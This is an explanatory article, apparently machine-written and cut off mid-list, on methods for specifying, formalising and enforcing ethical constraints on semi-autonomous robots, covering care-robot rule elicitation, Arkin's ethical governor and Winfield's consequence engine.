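# Methods for specifying and enforcing ethical constraints on semi-autonomous robots

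## What is an ethical constraint on a semi-autonomous robot?

An ethical constraint on a robot is a limit or duty that governs how the robot pursues its task. For example, a care robot whose task is to lead a patient through exercises may have a duty to close the door first because the patient dislikes being watched. Semi-autonomous robots act for minutes or hours without anyone steering them, so people have to specify these constraints in advance in a form the robot can follow.

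### Semi-autonomous robots

ISO's robotics vocabulary (2021) describes a robot as a programmed mechanism "with a degree of autonomy", and autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks without human intervention, based on the machine's current state and what it senses. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) places robots on a scale from full remote control to missions a machine completes alone. On this scale, a semi-autonomous robot handles some functions, often low-level ones, while a person keeps high-level control. For example, a drone pilot sets a waypoint and the autopilot flies there. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) instead describes a semi-autonomous system as one that can operate by itself under some conditions but may need a person's help to reach its goal, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when the next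 room is up a flight of stairs.

Zilberstein adds that no definition is universally accepted, and the standards do not settle the matter. In the draft of its next vocabulary, ISO (2025) reserves "semi-autonomous mode" for operation in which a program and a person's manual inputs determine the motion at the same time, and either can override the other. That definition would exclude most of the machines for which people write ethical constraints. It is more useful to define a semi-autonomous robot broadly, as one that carries out tasks by itself within limits and orders set by a person, who can supervise or intervene at least some of the time.

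When a person can step in depends on the robot. The running example in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) is a prototype from the ALMI project, a wheeled robot with an arm that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta at home, and calls emergency support if the person falls. The user is in the same room and can speak to the robot, but there may be nobody there with technical training. An underwater survey vehicle is much harder to reach, because radio hardly penetrates seawater. An operator approves its orders and launches it, but may be able to do very little until it surfaces.

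A delivery robot falls in between, with its supervisor at a desk some distance away. Starship's *robots rolling around the community* describes robots that alert the company's operations team when they need help, and a remote assistant then takes over the problem. *Attune* (2026), a study of how such operators pay attention, distinguishes this arrangement from one in which operators watch the camera feeds continuously. According to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, the Korean delivery platform's robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance in Seoul without intervention. They also cover more than 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves, so at that rate a person is still involved in about 56 kilometres a month. Such figures would not capture the work of a person who walks behind a robot and seldom touches it. The fieldwork behind *Is Robot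 Labor Labor?* (2026) found human operators quietly following delivery robots that appeared to be out alone, which the paper calls "staged autonomy".

Human help can come late or not at all. Zilberstein calls a semi-autonomous system "strong" only if it plans with human help in mind and always keeps itself in a safe state, even when people respond slowly or make mistakes. The same demand applies to ethical constraints, so a rule requiring the robot to ask a person first must also specify what the robot does if nobody answers.

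### Goals, safety limits and ethical constraints

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that supports patients with diabetes through physical training and a strict diet. At training time, the robot's *goal* is to run the exercise session. A *safety limit* for a robot like this would cap how fast its arms may move near the patient. ISO's draft vocabulary gives 250 millimetres per second as the reduced speed for robot arms.

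The *ethical constraint* concerns the door. When the patient is ready, the robot greets them in their own language and starts the session. If the patient cares about privacy, the robot closes the door first. If the room is also too warm, it asks permission to keep the door open. If it gets permission, it goes ahead with the session; otherwise it closes the door, alerts a nurse and does not start. The robot's purpose is the same throughout, but in the last case the constraint stops the robot from carrying it out. De Sanctis and colleagues say more generally that their rules determine how the system responds to particular conditions and do not change its overall objectives.

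Ethical constraints are not sharply separated from safety limits. The same authors treat the warm room as an ethical matter, under the principle of non-maleficence (not doing harm), but leave severe physical problems during exercise to the robot's ordinary mission logic rather than its ethical rules. Another team could draw the line elsewhere. As a rough guide, a safety limit concerns physical quantities and holds for everyone, whereas an ethical constraint often depends on what a particular person wants, knows or has agreed to. The arm-speed cap is the same for every patient, but what the robot should do about the door depends on the patient.

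Some ethical constraints require an action, such as calling for help after a fall, and some go against the user's instructions. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the example of a passenger who cannot order an autonomous car to ignore traffic law. Ethics can also conflict with the law. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) allows for exceptional circumstances in which a machine abandons its goal, or breaks a legal or professional rule, to save a life. It concludes that people then need assurance that the machine breaks rules only for justifiable reasons.

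A robot does not have to be a moral agent to be ethically constrained. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, a 2018 survey of machine ethics, Dennis and Slavkovik distinguish implicitly ethical machines, whose designers make the moral judgements beforehand, from explicitly ethical ones, which make moral judgements while choosing an action. They think implicitly ethical machines are clearly better where possible, because people can evaluate the machine's choices while still building it. But they hold that explicit ethical reasoning is the only option in settings too complex or unpredictable for designers to foresee. Much of the disagreement over how to constrain robots is about how common such settings are.

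### Specifying, representing, enforcing and verifying

Getting from a patient's wish for privacy to a robot that reliably closes the door takes four separate jobs.

*Specifying* a constraint means stating what the robot must do, when, and with which exceptions, in words that a nurse and an engineer both understand. De Sanctis and colleagues arrived at nine rules for their robot, which they revised among themselves and then with outside experts. They wrote the rules in SLEEC, a format for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms.

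*Representing* a constraint formally means rewriting its wording in a notation with one exact meaning, which takes judgment. In the formal version, "the room is too warm" becomes a temperature of 26 °C or above, and "the user cares about privacy" becomes a true-or-false value that the robot has to get from somewhere.

*Enforcing* the constraint means making the running robot comply with it. Runtime enforcement changes the robot's behaviour so that the door closes, whereas a monitor can only report that the door is open.

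*Verifying* the result means producing evidence that the robot meets its requirements. ISO distinguishes this from validation, which is evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. If the robot closes the door whenever the rule applies, it passes verification. Validation covers whether 26 °C is a sensible threshold for a frail patient, since a robot can perfectly obey a badly chosen rule. De Sanctis and colleagues find that work on rules of this type has mainly gone into writing, formalising and checking them, and that implementation and testing are largely unexplored.

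Two tools come up repeatedly in the formal part of this work. The first is *temporal logic*. Ordinary logic deals with statements that are true or false at one moment; temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so that a formula can describe a whole stretch of behaviour. The door constraint, slightly simplified, comes out as:

always ( (session ∧ wants privacy ∧ ¬agreed to open door) → door closed )

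Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". An observer can detect a breach of this formula as soon as it happens, but cannot detect a breach of "the robot eventually calls for help", because the call might still come however long the observer has waited. Constraints that impose a duty therefore usually need a deadline, and some temporal logics include clocks to express deadlines.

The second tool, *model checking*, automatically searches every state that a formal model of the system can reach. It either establishes that a property holds throughout or returns a counterexample, a specific sequence of events that violates the property. Calinescu and colleagues give a counterexample that testing in a real kitchen might never have revealed. It comes from a version of the ALMI robot whose designers had let it finish its current job before responding to an emergency. The person falls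 while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes five minutes to call for support, one minute longer than the rule allowed.

The search covers only the model, though, which may not match the real world. Dennis and Slavkovik report a case in which a model checker's calculations of how likely a robot was to rescue a person from danger differed greatly from experimental results, largely because the modelled environment differed from the real one.

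### Where a constraint can act in the controller

A robot's controller is the hardware and software that monitors and directs its behaviour. Most controllers divide this work into roughly three layers. *Sensing* turns raw signals into facts the rest of the system can use. On the rehabilitation robot, it turns a camera feed into a count of repetitions, and data from the patient's smartwatch into a heart rate and a glucose trend. *Planning* selects tasks and puts them in order. *Execution* carries them out, down to the commands for individual motors. De Sanctis and colleagues call their planning component the behaviour manager; it dispatches tasks to separate task executors, which handle the low-level work.

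A constraint can take effect before any of these layers runs, in the orders that a person approves. For an underwater vehicle out of contact with its operator, this approval may be the last chance for a human to exercise judgement. Within the planner, a constraint rules out unacceptable plans, but the robot can still look for another route to its goal. Below the planner, a separate component can inspect each proposed action and block or replace it, as an *ethical governor* does. The enforcement component of De Sanctis and colleagues is also outside the planner. It assesses the situation, determines what the rules require and gives the behaviour manager a task that takes precedence over its existing plan. At the execution layer, a constraint can only be something simple and fast, like the cap on arm speed, and it can't depend on consent because motor commands carry no information about it.

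Some constraints limit sensing directly, for instance by keeping a camera off in a bathroom, but nearly all the others depend on it, since a robot cannot respect a refusal it has failed to recognise. Dennis and Slavkovik remark that researchers in machine ethics generally assume that detailed, sometimes subtle information about the situation will be available, but seldom say so. Calinescu and colleagues add that a person's consent may stand for days or weeks before it needs renewing, while the robot's sensing and decision cycles take fractions of a second. Engineers therefore have to decide how often the robot should recheck each ethically relevant fact.

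### What "repeatable" means

Advocates of a method for constraining robots often call it repeatable, and the word covers at least three different claims.

One is that a second team, following the same method for the same robot, would *derive* equivalent constraints. De Sanctis and colleagues took their procedure for eliciting rules from earlier work by another group, which is evidence that outsiders can follow it, but not yet that they would derive equivalent constraints. Testing that would require two teams to apply the method to the same robot and a comparison of the rules they produced.

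Another is about *transfer*, meaning that the same constraints work on a different robot. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) supports this by separating abstract norms from their meaning in a concrete setting. The norm stays fixed, and engineers supply a new mapping for each kind of machine or place. "Close the door" might map to a push with an arm on one robot and a radio signal to a motorised hinge on another.

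The remaining claim is that repeating a test gives the same result. Robotics has long had a mechanical version of this, pose repeatability, which ISO defines as how closely a robot's positions agree when it receives the same command several times from the same direction. For ethical constraints, the test might be a model-checking run, which gives the same result every time on the same model, or a trial with people in a real room, where results may vary.

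A rule can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a privacy rule that a programmer wrote by hand might pass the same test a thousand times, even though no other team could reconstruct how the programmer arrived at it and no other robot could run its code.

Repeatable methods have two main alternatives. General statements of AI ethics, such as UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* and the OECD's AI Principles, set out values like dignity, fairness and transparency for every application of AI and leave it to developers and regulators to apply them. The other approach is to build ethical control into a particular robot architecture, using a governor or similar component that designers fit to that robot's planner, sensors and tasks.

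## How does an ethics principle become a rule for a particular robot?

To follow a principle such as "respect the user's autonomy", a robot needs more specific rules, each linking a situation it can detect to an action it can take. Engineers call finding these rules *elicitation*, because most of the knowledge has to come from other people, such as future users, nurses and lawyers.

### What general principles settle

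The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains its AI Principles, lists "autonomy of individuals" among the values that everyone who develops or operates AI should respect. The OECD also wants them to provide safeguards, such as a capacity for human oversight, "in a manner appropriate to the context". The designer of a care robot can conclude from this that someone must be able to supervise and override it. The text does not define what counts as a user's decision or specify when the robot may question one.

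UNESCO is more specific in its Recommendation, which calls for particular attention to robots used to care for older people and people with disabilities. Users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system that imitates one, to refuse the interaction, and to ask for a human instead. These provisions rule out a care robot that passes for a person or that the user cannot send away. UNESCO also holds that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

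The rule writer still has to settle whether a nod counts as agreement, whether the robot may ask again at noon if the user refused a wash that morning, and whom it should follow if the user and their daughter give opposite instructions. The rules must also cover what the robot does if the user refuses insulin, a case where autonomy clashes with non-maleficence. UNESCO expects such clashes and wants people to resolve them by assessing the context. It also wants any limit on a person's rights to have a lawful basis and to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. This guidance describes how to decide, but whoever writes the robot's rules must still make the decision about insulin.

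General principles have advantages, though. Non-maleficence applies to a robot that opens curtains, to an underwater vehicle and to machines nobody has built yet, whereas a rule about curtains is no use to the underwater vehicle's operator. Another advantage, according to Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, is that principles help to identify what counts as an ethical concern. For example, people who did not already have privacy in mind would probably see nothing wrong with a robot that opens the curtains whenever the user asks.

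Principles also carry an authority that a robotics team lacks. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted its Recommendation in 2021. The OECD drew on a group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities, and 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, now endorse the resulting principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. An engineer who protects users' privacy can therefore appeal to a value that governments have publicly accepted. But no government has endorsed the engineer's interpretation of that value, for example that privacy outweighs a request to open the curtains.

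### From principles to a first rule

Townsend and colleagues offer a step-by-step method for turning a value into a rule. Their example is a robot that helps someone dress at home and monitors their well-being, as a human carer would. Participants should include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and developers.

The group needs a list of what the robot can sense and do, because a rule about facial expressions is useless for a robot that cannot recognise them. The dressing robot has cameras that estimate the user's pose, speech recognition, a touchscreen and a link to a remote support team. The user wears a smartwatch that detects falls. The robot can also read the temperature in the house and control the lights and curtains. Capabilities can cause ethical problems as well as solve them. A camera-based motion sensor, for instance, threatens privacy more than an infrared one.

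Townsend and colleagues choose a robot's principles from a list that begins with seven basic duties proposed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including fidelity, justice and non-maleficence (avoiding harm). They add autonomy and other values from medical ethics, law, professional codes, and religious and cultural sources. They leave the list unranked because they think a principle's importance depends on the situation. For the dressing robot, they select autonomy, privacy, non-maleficence and beneficence (doing good).

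Each principle then needs a *proxy*, a concrete stand-in that the robot can check. For autonomy, the proxies are the user's assent or consent and the user's instructions. For privacy, they are keeping other people from seeing the user undressed and protecting personal data. For non-maleficence, they are physical and psychological health.

Next, the group maps these proxies to the robot's capabilities. Speech recognition serves autonomy because it lets the robot hear the user's instructions and assent. The curtain control affects visual privacy. A voice-only call to the support team serves two principles, because a distressed user can get help without appearing on camera undressed. The robot may need a rule for each link between a proxy and a capability.

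Sometimes the mapping shows that the robot lacks a capability it needs. Calinescu and colleagues report that work on their cooking robot's ethical requirements led to a check on whether the user is busy, so that the robot can postpone a mealtime reminder. The group can also remove a capability if its problems outweigh its benefits.

Proxies make principles usable, but they are incomplete. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a set of rules about privacy will not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. This is especially worrying for assent, because a person with dementia may say yes to whatever the robot proposes. The robot then satisfies the proxy although the person has hardly made a decision. A robot that treats anything other than a yes as a refusal will also count an unconscious person as refusing help. Read literally, Calinescu and colleagues' rule for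 a fallen user has this flaw.

### The curtain rule

The map yields simple default rules. One of them serves autonomy: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.

The group now looks for concerns that the default rule raises. This robot helps people dress, so the user may have few clothes on when they ask it to open the curtains, and opening them would let people outside see the user. Autonomy and privacy therefore conflict. Townsend and colleagues judge privacy more important here, so they add a *defeater*, an "unless" clause that replaces the normal response. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.

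The group then examines the longer rule for new concerns. A person whose robot refuses to open their own curtains may become very upset, which counts as psychological harm. Townsend and colleagues rate this harm as severe and add another defeater: if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all. They record how each defeater affects the principles at stake:

| Defeater | Autonomy | Psychological health | Privacy | Explainability |
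|---|---|---|---|---|
| User undressed: keep the curtains closed and explain | Worse | Worse | Better | Better |
| User highly distressed: open the curtains | Better | Better | Worse | Not rated |

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) describes the general pattern of a rule as a condition with an obligation, followed by any number of "unless" clauses, each with its own condition and obligation. As De Sanctis and colleagues interpret this pattern, when several clauses apply at once, the last of them takes priority.

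The finished rule is still too vague for a robot to run. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) defines the words "undressed" and "highly distressed" with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The user scores each type of garment and sets a threshold for being dressed. In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.8, a T-shirt scores 0.4 and trousers score 0.5. Someone wearing both reaches 0.9 and counts as dressed, while someone wearing only the T-shirt does not. A nightgown scores 0.8, so it is enough by itself.

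This approach respects users' autonomy by letting them decide what counts as dressed. Distress is harder to assess. Assadi and Inverardi estimate it from age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate, and they class a 40-year-old's heart rate as high only above 180 beats per minute. Someone can be very upset at a much lower heart rate, so the estimate depends heavily on how the robot combines the measurements.

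In *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) suggest that a robot could infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. The defeater that protects the user from distress therefore depends on monitoring their body, face and voice, which raises its own privacy concerns. To apply the other defeater, the robot has to establish whether the user is undressed, probably with a camera.

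### When people disagree about the rule

Reasonable people could reject either defeater. Privacy in this example protects the user, who may be happy to give it up. Another group might have the robot warn the user that they are undressed, then open the curtains if asked again. The distress clause also gives users a reason to shout, since shouting may get the curtains opened.

Townsend and colleagues leave such choices to the people in the group, who judge which principle is more important in the situation and how severe the effects on each would be. They do not expect discussion to always produce agreement, and it may even sharpen a disagreement. They also do not think that handing a moral conflict to a machine would settle it, because people would start arguing about whether the machine's output was legitimate. When a conflict cannot be resolved, they want the group to identify it and adopt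 a policy for how to proceed.

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) works through a harder case, in which a user refuses medication. It uses a *decision ladder*, a diagram that follows a decision from the first alert, up to the choice between goals, and back down to action. The robot handles the lower steps, such as noticing that a medicine is due and that the user has refused it. People choose in advance between respecting the user's autonomy and preventing harm. The researchers ask them to reason behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, as if they did not know whether they would be the patient, the nurse or a relative.

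The result is four rules:

- If the medicine is critical and highly urgent, as insulin may be, the robot gives it and calls support immediately.
- If the medicine is critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic, the robot waits two hours before giving it and calling support.
- If the medicine is not critical, such as a vitamin, the robot does not give it, and counts the refusal.
- After ten refusals in a row of a non-critical medicine, the robot calls support and resets the count.

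The case is hypothetical, and the researchers leave consulting real carers and patients to future work. The rules therefore show how a group could record its choices, but not what it would choose.

Patients might well object to the insulin rule. In English law, an adult with the mental capacity to decide may refuse even life-saving treatment, and none of the four rules checks for capacity. It is also unclear how a robot would inject an unwilling patient. The rule is also hard to reconcile with UNESCO's position on life-and-death decisions. A defender could reply that people made this decision when they wrote the rule and that the robot only carries it out, but those people decided for every future patient without having met any of them.

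The rules also changed when the researchers put them into code. The written antibiotic rule covers moderate and low urgency, but the code covers only low, so a medicine of moderate urgency falls under the one-minute deadline for urgent ones. The written rule also requires the robot to wait two hours, but the code lets it act at any time within two hours. For vitamins, the code has the robot count the refusal but no longer forbids it to give the pill. A nurse who had approved the written rules would not have approved these changes, so the people who agree on a rule should also check the coded version, translated back into plain language.

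### When to stop adding exceptions

Each defeater can raise a new concern, so a group needs a way to decide when a rule is finished. In the 2022 method, Townsend and colleagues stop when it is reasonably obvious that further refinement would add nothing relevant, or would no longer increase anyone's confidence in the rule. This is a judgement, and two groups could easily stop at different points. They accept this because they do not believe that anyone could write a rule that includes all its exceptions. They cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules could cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance.

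Their examples show how easily gaps can remain in the rules. They mention that the robot could safely open the curtains at night with the lights off, but the final rule has no such exception. Another rule has the robot close the curtains when it dresses the user, but only below the third floor. On the fifth floor, the robot could therefore dress someone with the curtains open, yet refuse to open closed curtains when the same person is equally undressed.

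A group can be more systematic about the conditions it has already named by checking every combination of them. The curtain rule has two yes-or-no conditions, undressed and highly distressed, which give four combinations that people can discuss in a few minutes. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations, so the group would need software to go through them. Checking combinations won't reveal a condition nobody has thought of, such as a window cleaner on the other side of the glass.

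Calinescu and colleagues conclude that if a team cannot find a stable combination of capabilities and rules during elicitation, a robot that meets people's expectations is not feasible with the available technology or resources, and the team should halt the process.

### Law as an input

Groups can negotiate over most of these inputs, but not over the law. Calinescu and colleagues intend their cooking robot for use in the EU, so they treat the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation as mandatory. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which sets health and safety requirements for machines, is also relevant to a physical robot. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation take effect in stages, so a team has to check which duties apply on the date it puts the robot on the market. A British version of the robot would face different requirements, including guidance from the Care Quality Commission,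 which regulates care providers in England.

Townsend and colleagues turn two legal duties into rules for the dressing robot. The robot must collect only the minimum of personal information, and it must inform the user when it uses emotion recognition to detect distress. The AI Act was still a proposal when they wrote, but the version the EU adopted in 2024 also requires anyone who deploys an emotion-recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. This duty affects the curtain rule because the robot may need emotion recognition to apply the rule's clause about distress.

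In this set of worked examples, the two legal rules have no defeaters, while the other three rules each have at least one. This makes sense because a group may decide that distress outweighs privacy, but it cannot exempt itself from a statute, so any exception to a legal rule has to come from the law.

However, legal wording can be as open to interpretation as a principle. For example, a requirement to collect only the minimum personal information leaves that minimum undefined. A robot that judges distress from heart rate, face and voice probably makes fewer mistakes than one that relies on heart rate alone, but it collects more data. Lawyers and engineers have to decide together how much data the task requires.

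### Design standards and learning from cases

Teams can also follow a design standard to turn principles into protective measures or system requirements. The British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016 and with a 2023 edition, is a guide to the ethical design of robots. It applies the logic of safety engineering. Designers identify ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy, assess the risk of each, and choose measures to reduce it. The result is a risk assessment with a list of protective measures. Under IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, a project team finds out what its stakeholders value, ranks those values, and turns them into system requirements that the team can trace back to particular values.

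Both standards can lead to changes in the product itself as well as its behaviour. A team that treated exposure at the window as a hazard might fit net curtains, which let in light but block the view. The robot would then rarely have to choose between autonomy and privacy.

A design process can also limit what the robot decides. In *Engineering-Based Design Methodology for Embedding Ethics in Autonomous Robots*, Robertson, Abbas and colleagues (2019) apply *co-design*, in which users join the design team as partners, to a camera capsule that a patient swallows. Future versions would steer themselves through the gut and release drugs. Robertson and colleagues argue that a robot's freedom to make decisions with ethical consequences should match its ability to recognise those consequences. A capsule that cannot tell when releasing a drug might harm the patient should therefore leave that decision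 to a doctor. For some robots, limiting decisions in this way may work better than adding more exceptions to the rules.

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson instead start from cases in which people generally agree on the ethically preferable action. According to their website, *Machine Ethics*, they identify the features that matter in these cases and the duties that correspond to those features. They then derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and build it into a system that uses it to choose and justify actions. Their program GenEth derives the principle by searching for a general one that fits all the agreed cases. In their work on eldercare, a robot reminds a patient to take medicine and, if the patient refuses, decides when to tell a supervisor.

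Suppose that when a patient refuses a dose, a robot can either accept the refusal or alert a nurse. Suppose also that ethicists agree it should accept the refusal of a vitamin but alert the nurse about refused insulin. The harm that an alert would prevent scores 1 for the vitamin and 4 for the insulin, on a scale from 0 to 4. The principles "alert the nurse if the score is at least 2" and "alert the nurse if the score is 4" both fit these judgements, but they give different answers for a refused antibiotic with a score of 3. More cases would narrow the choice if the ethicists agreed about them.

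A robot can apply the output while it runs, as it can with the curtain rule, but the output is more general because it compares any two actions that someone has scored on the same duties. However, someone has to supply those scores, and the method has little input to use where ethicists disagree. Some critics also object to its reliance on moral intuition, which may be mistaken even when widely shared.

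### Would a second team get the same result?

Townsend and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept and do not compare rules written by different teams. Two teams working on the same robot would probably list similar capabilities and both include the best-known principles. They would be more likely to disagree about proxies, which principle should prevail, and when to stop.

Assadi and Inverardi's rewrite of the curtain rule in a different form provides a small piece of evidence. Once the user has asked, their version moves the curtains exactly as the original does, but it omits the request that triggers the rule and the explanation the robot gives when it refuses. These differences appeared even though Assadi and Inverardi started with a finished rule, and a team that started with "respect autonomy" would have many more opportunities to diverge.

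Teams that follow the same design standard should produce documents with the same structure, and if they share a list of hazards, they are likely to raise some of the same concerns. They could still choose very different measures. For example, one team might fit net curtains, while another might program the robot to refuse.

Of these methods, GenEth has the most repeatable final step, because a program derives the principle. Two teams that give it the same cases, scores and settings should get the same principle. Teams that collect their own cases may get different ones, as the antibiotic example shows.

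A good record of the process is useful even if two teams reach different rules. Someone who disagrees with the curtain rule can see from the table of effects that the team that wrote it put privacy above autonomy, and then put the user's distress above privacy. They can challenge either decision without starting again from the principles.

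## What did the first robots with built-in ethical control show?

Early builders of ethical robots concentrated on enforcing existing rules. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, used the laws of war, while Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Each built a component that checks a robot's next action and can override its controller.

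### Arkin's governor for armed robots

Arkin hypothesized that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers. The US Army funded his research with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM. The research's best-known product is the *ethical governor*, which Arkin named after the device that keeps a steam engine running within set bounds. The governor sits between the robot's controller and its actuators, the parts that move the robot or fire a weapon.

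Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), describe the governor's job in terms of sets. The controller proposes a response, ρ (rho), from the set of everything the robot could do. Some lethal responses belong to a forbidden set, P-unethical. The governor has to ensure that:

ρ ∉ P-unethical

Here ∉ means "is not a member of". If the proposed response is in the forbidden set, the governor replaces it with no action or with an acceptable alternative. The governor examines only lethal responses, so it would not check whether a drone may film a family at home.

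Nobody can list every forbidden response in advance, so the governor works out whether a response is forbidden from a set of constraints. Each constraint is a record that gives its type (prohibition or obligation), its legal origin, a description in plain language, whether it is active on this mission, and a logical formula. For example, the prohibition that protects cultural property applies when this formula is true:

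target identified ∧ target near cultural landmark

Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force on a particular mission. Obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement.

The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It then checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, that no prohibition applies, and that at least one obligation does. If all three checks pass, it searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. The robot holds its fire if any check fails or if even that harm is out of proportion to the target's military importance.

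When the governor blocks an attack, it alerts the operator and reports the constraint responsible to the robot's planner, which can look for another course of action. The operator can still overrule the governor, but in Arkin's design this requires two people to sign off, and military lawyers receive a message so that they can review the decision afterwards.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a simulator called MissionLab. In one scenario, loosely modelled on a real event, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it may attack. Its controller attacks any identified enemy by default, but the governor classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocks the attack and reports why. In another scenario, the drone is obliged to attack a convoy close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejects weapon release positions that would damage either building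 and selects one that spares both but could kill the people in the taxi.

These scenarios show that the logic produces the intended answer when the robot has accurate information, which a simulator can supply. Arkin and colleagues assumed that a real robot would be able to identify its targets accurately, and acknowledged that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. If a governor misclassified mourners as soldiers, or failed to detect the cemetery, it would still apply its rules correctly, but to false information.

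The team also designed a component that responds to some of these errors after the event. If an attack does more damage than the governor predicted, a number that the researchers call guilt goes up:

guilt added = a × (β − θ)

Here β measures how bad the outcome was, θ is a threshold for that robot, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. As total guilt rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons for the rest of the mission, starting with the most destructive. The scaling factor may be lower on important missions, so the same civilian deaths would add less guilt. Because the mechanism responds only after harm has occurred, it can prevent a repetition but not the first mistake.

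Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the system "was not intended to be fielded" and that it should operate only in narrow situations, such as clearing a building, because nobody could encode all the laws of war. The academic overview *Machine Ethics* confirms that Arkin did not test the governor on real robots.

### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin's laboratory later adapted the governor for healthcare. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, which makes it hard for caregivers to tell how they feel and can damage the relationship. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) describes a governor for a robot that attends sessions between patients and caregivers and intervenes when someone's dignity is at risk.

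Shim and Arkin kept the part of the governor that turns sensor data into true-or-false statements, and most of the format for constraints. They replaced the constraints themselves with if-then rules, each with its own response, because a mediator needs a choice of things to say and do, while the military governor only had to grant or refuse permission to fire. The new governor also starts actions itself instead of waiting for a controller to propose one.

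Under its six rules, the robot intervenes if the patient yells, swears, interrupts, stays quiet for too long or leaves before the session ends, or if either person is in danger. To detect yelling, it measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes, then listens for a voice that stays well above that level. It then turns its head towards the patient and says, for example, "Let's calm down now." If the yelling continues, the robot does not repeat this response.

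Shim and Arkin wanted to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver, but five of these rules apply only to the patient, so a caregiver who shouted would not trigger them. This may be partly because the rules about anger draw on a manual for treating substance abuse and on advice for dealing with angry patients. A specialist in occupational therapy for Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules and asked for changes so that the robot would not blame patients. The rule about quiet patients could also lead the robot to mistake a symptom for withdrawal, because Parkinson's often softens a person's voice.

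The laboratory then put the governor on a humanoid robot, filmed it intervening in staged sessions, and interviewed people aged 60 or over about the videos (Shim, *Intervening Ethical Governor*). *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?* (Torres, 2017) reports that nine older adults took part. They approved of the robot's attention to safety, but disliked its commanding, critical tone and raised concerns about privacy and consent. One said they would smack a robot that told them to calm down. The robot in the videos was following its rules, so the problem was in the rules.

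### Winfield's consequence engine

Winfield's group had robots predict the results of their actions using what they called a *consequence engine*. This simulator runs alongside the robot's controller and contains a model of the robot and its surroundings. In a version for ordinary safety described on Robohub, a robotics news site, the robot generates several possible next actions, simulates each one and rules out any that prove unsafe. The controller then chooses among the remaining actions as usual.

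In *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu added an ethical rule that lets a robot risk its own safety to protect someone else. They tested it on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Elektor, an electronics magazine, describes a trial in which one robot is moving towards a goal while another, standing in for a human, heads towards a hole. The simulations predict that the first robot will reach its goal if it moves ahead to the left, and block the "human" if it moves ahead to the right. Saving the human takes precedence, so the robot goes right.

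The robot did less well when two "humans" were in danger at once. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes a run in which it dithered and saved neither. This can happen when a robot keeps re-evaluating two rescues that score almost the same, because a small movement may reverse their order. Winfield called the robot "minimally ethical" but did not expect an ethicist to accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

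### The ethical layer and its four experiments

*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) develops the consequence engine into an ethical layer that engineers could add to an existing controller. One module generates possible actions, another predicts their outcomes, and a third scores those outcomes and can override the controller. The design also includes a module for explaining the robot's choices to people, which Vanderelst and Winfield did not build.

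The experimenters tested the layer on a Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall, with a second Nao playing the human. The robots walked around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two marked places, A and B, and the experimenters could designate either as dangerous. Overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets. The "human" walked at less than half the robot's speed, which gave the robot a better chance of intercepting it.

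About once a second, the layer went through these steps:

1. It inferred from the direction of the human's gaze whether the human was heading for A or B, and assumed a straight path.
2. It generated up to five destinations for the robot: A, B and three points along the human's path.
3. It simulated a walk to each destination. If the two were going to come within half a metre of each other, it assumed that both would stop.
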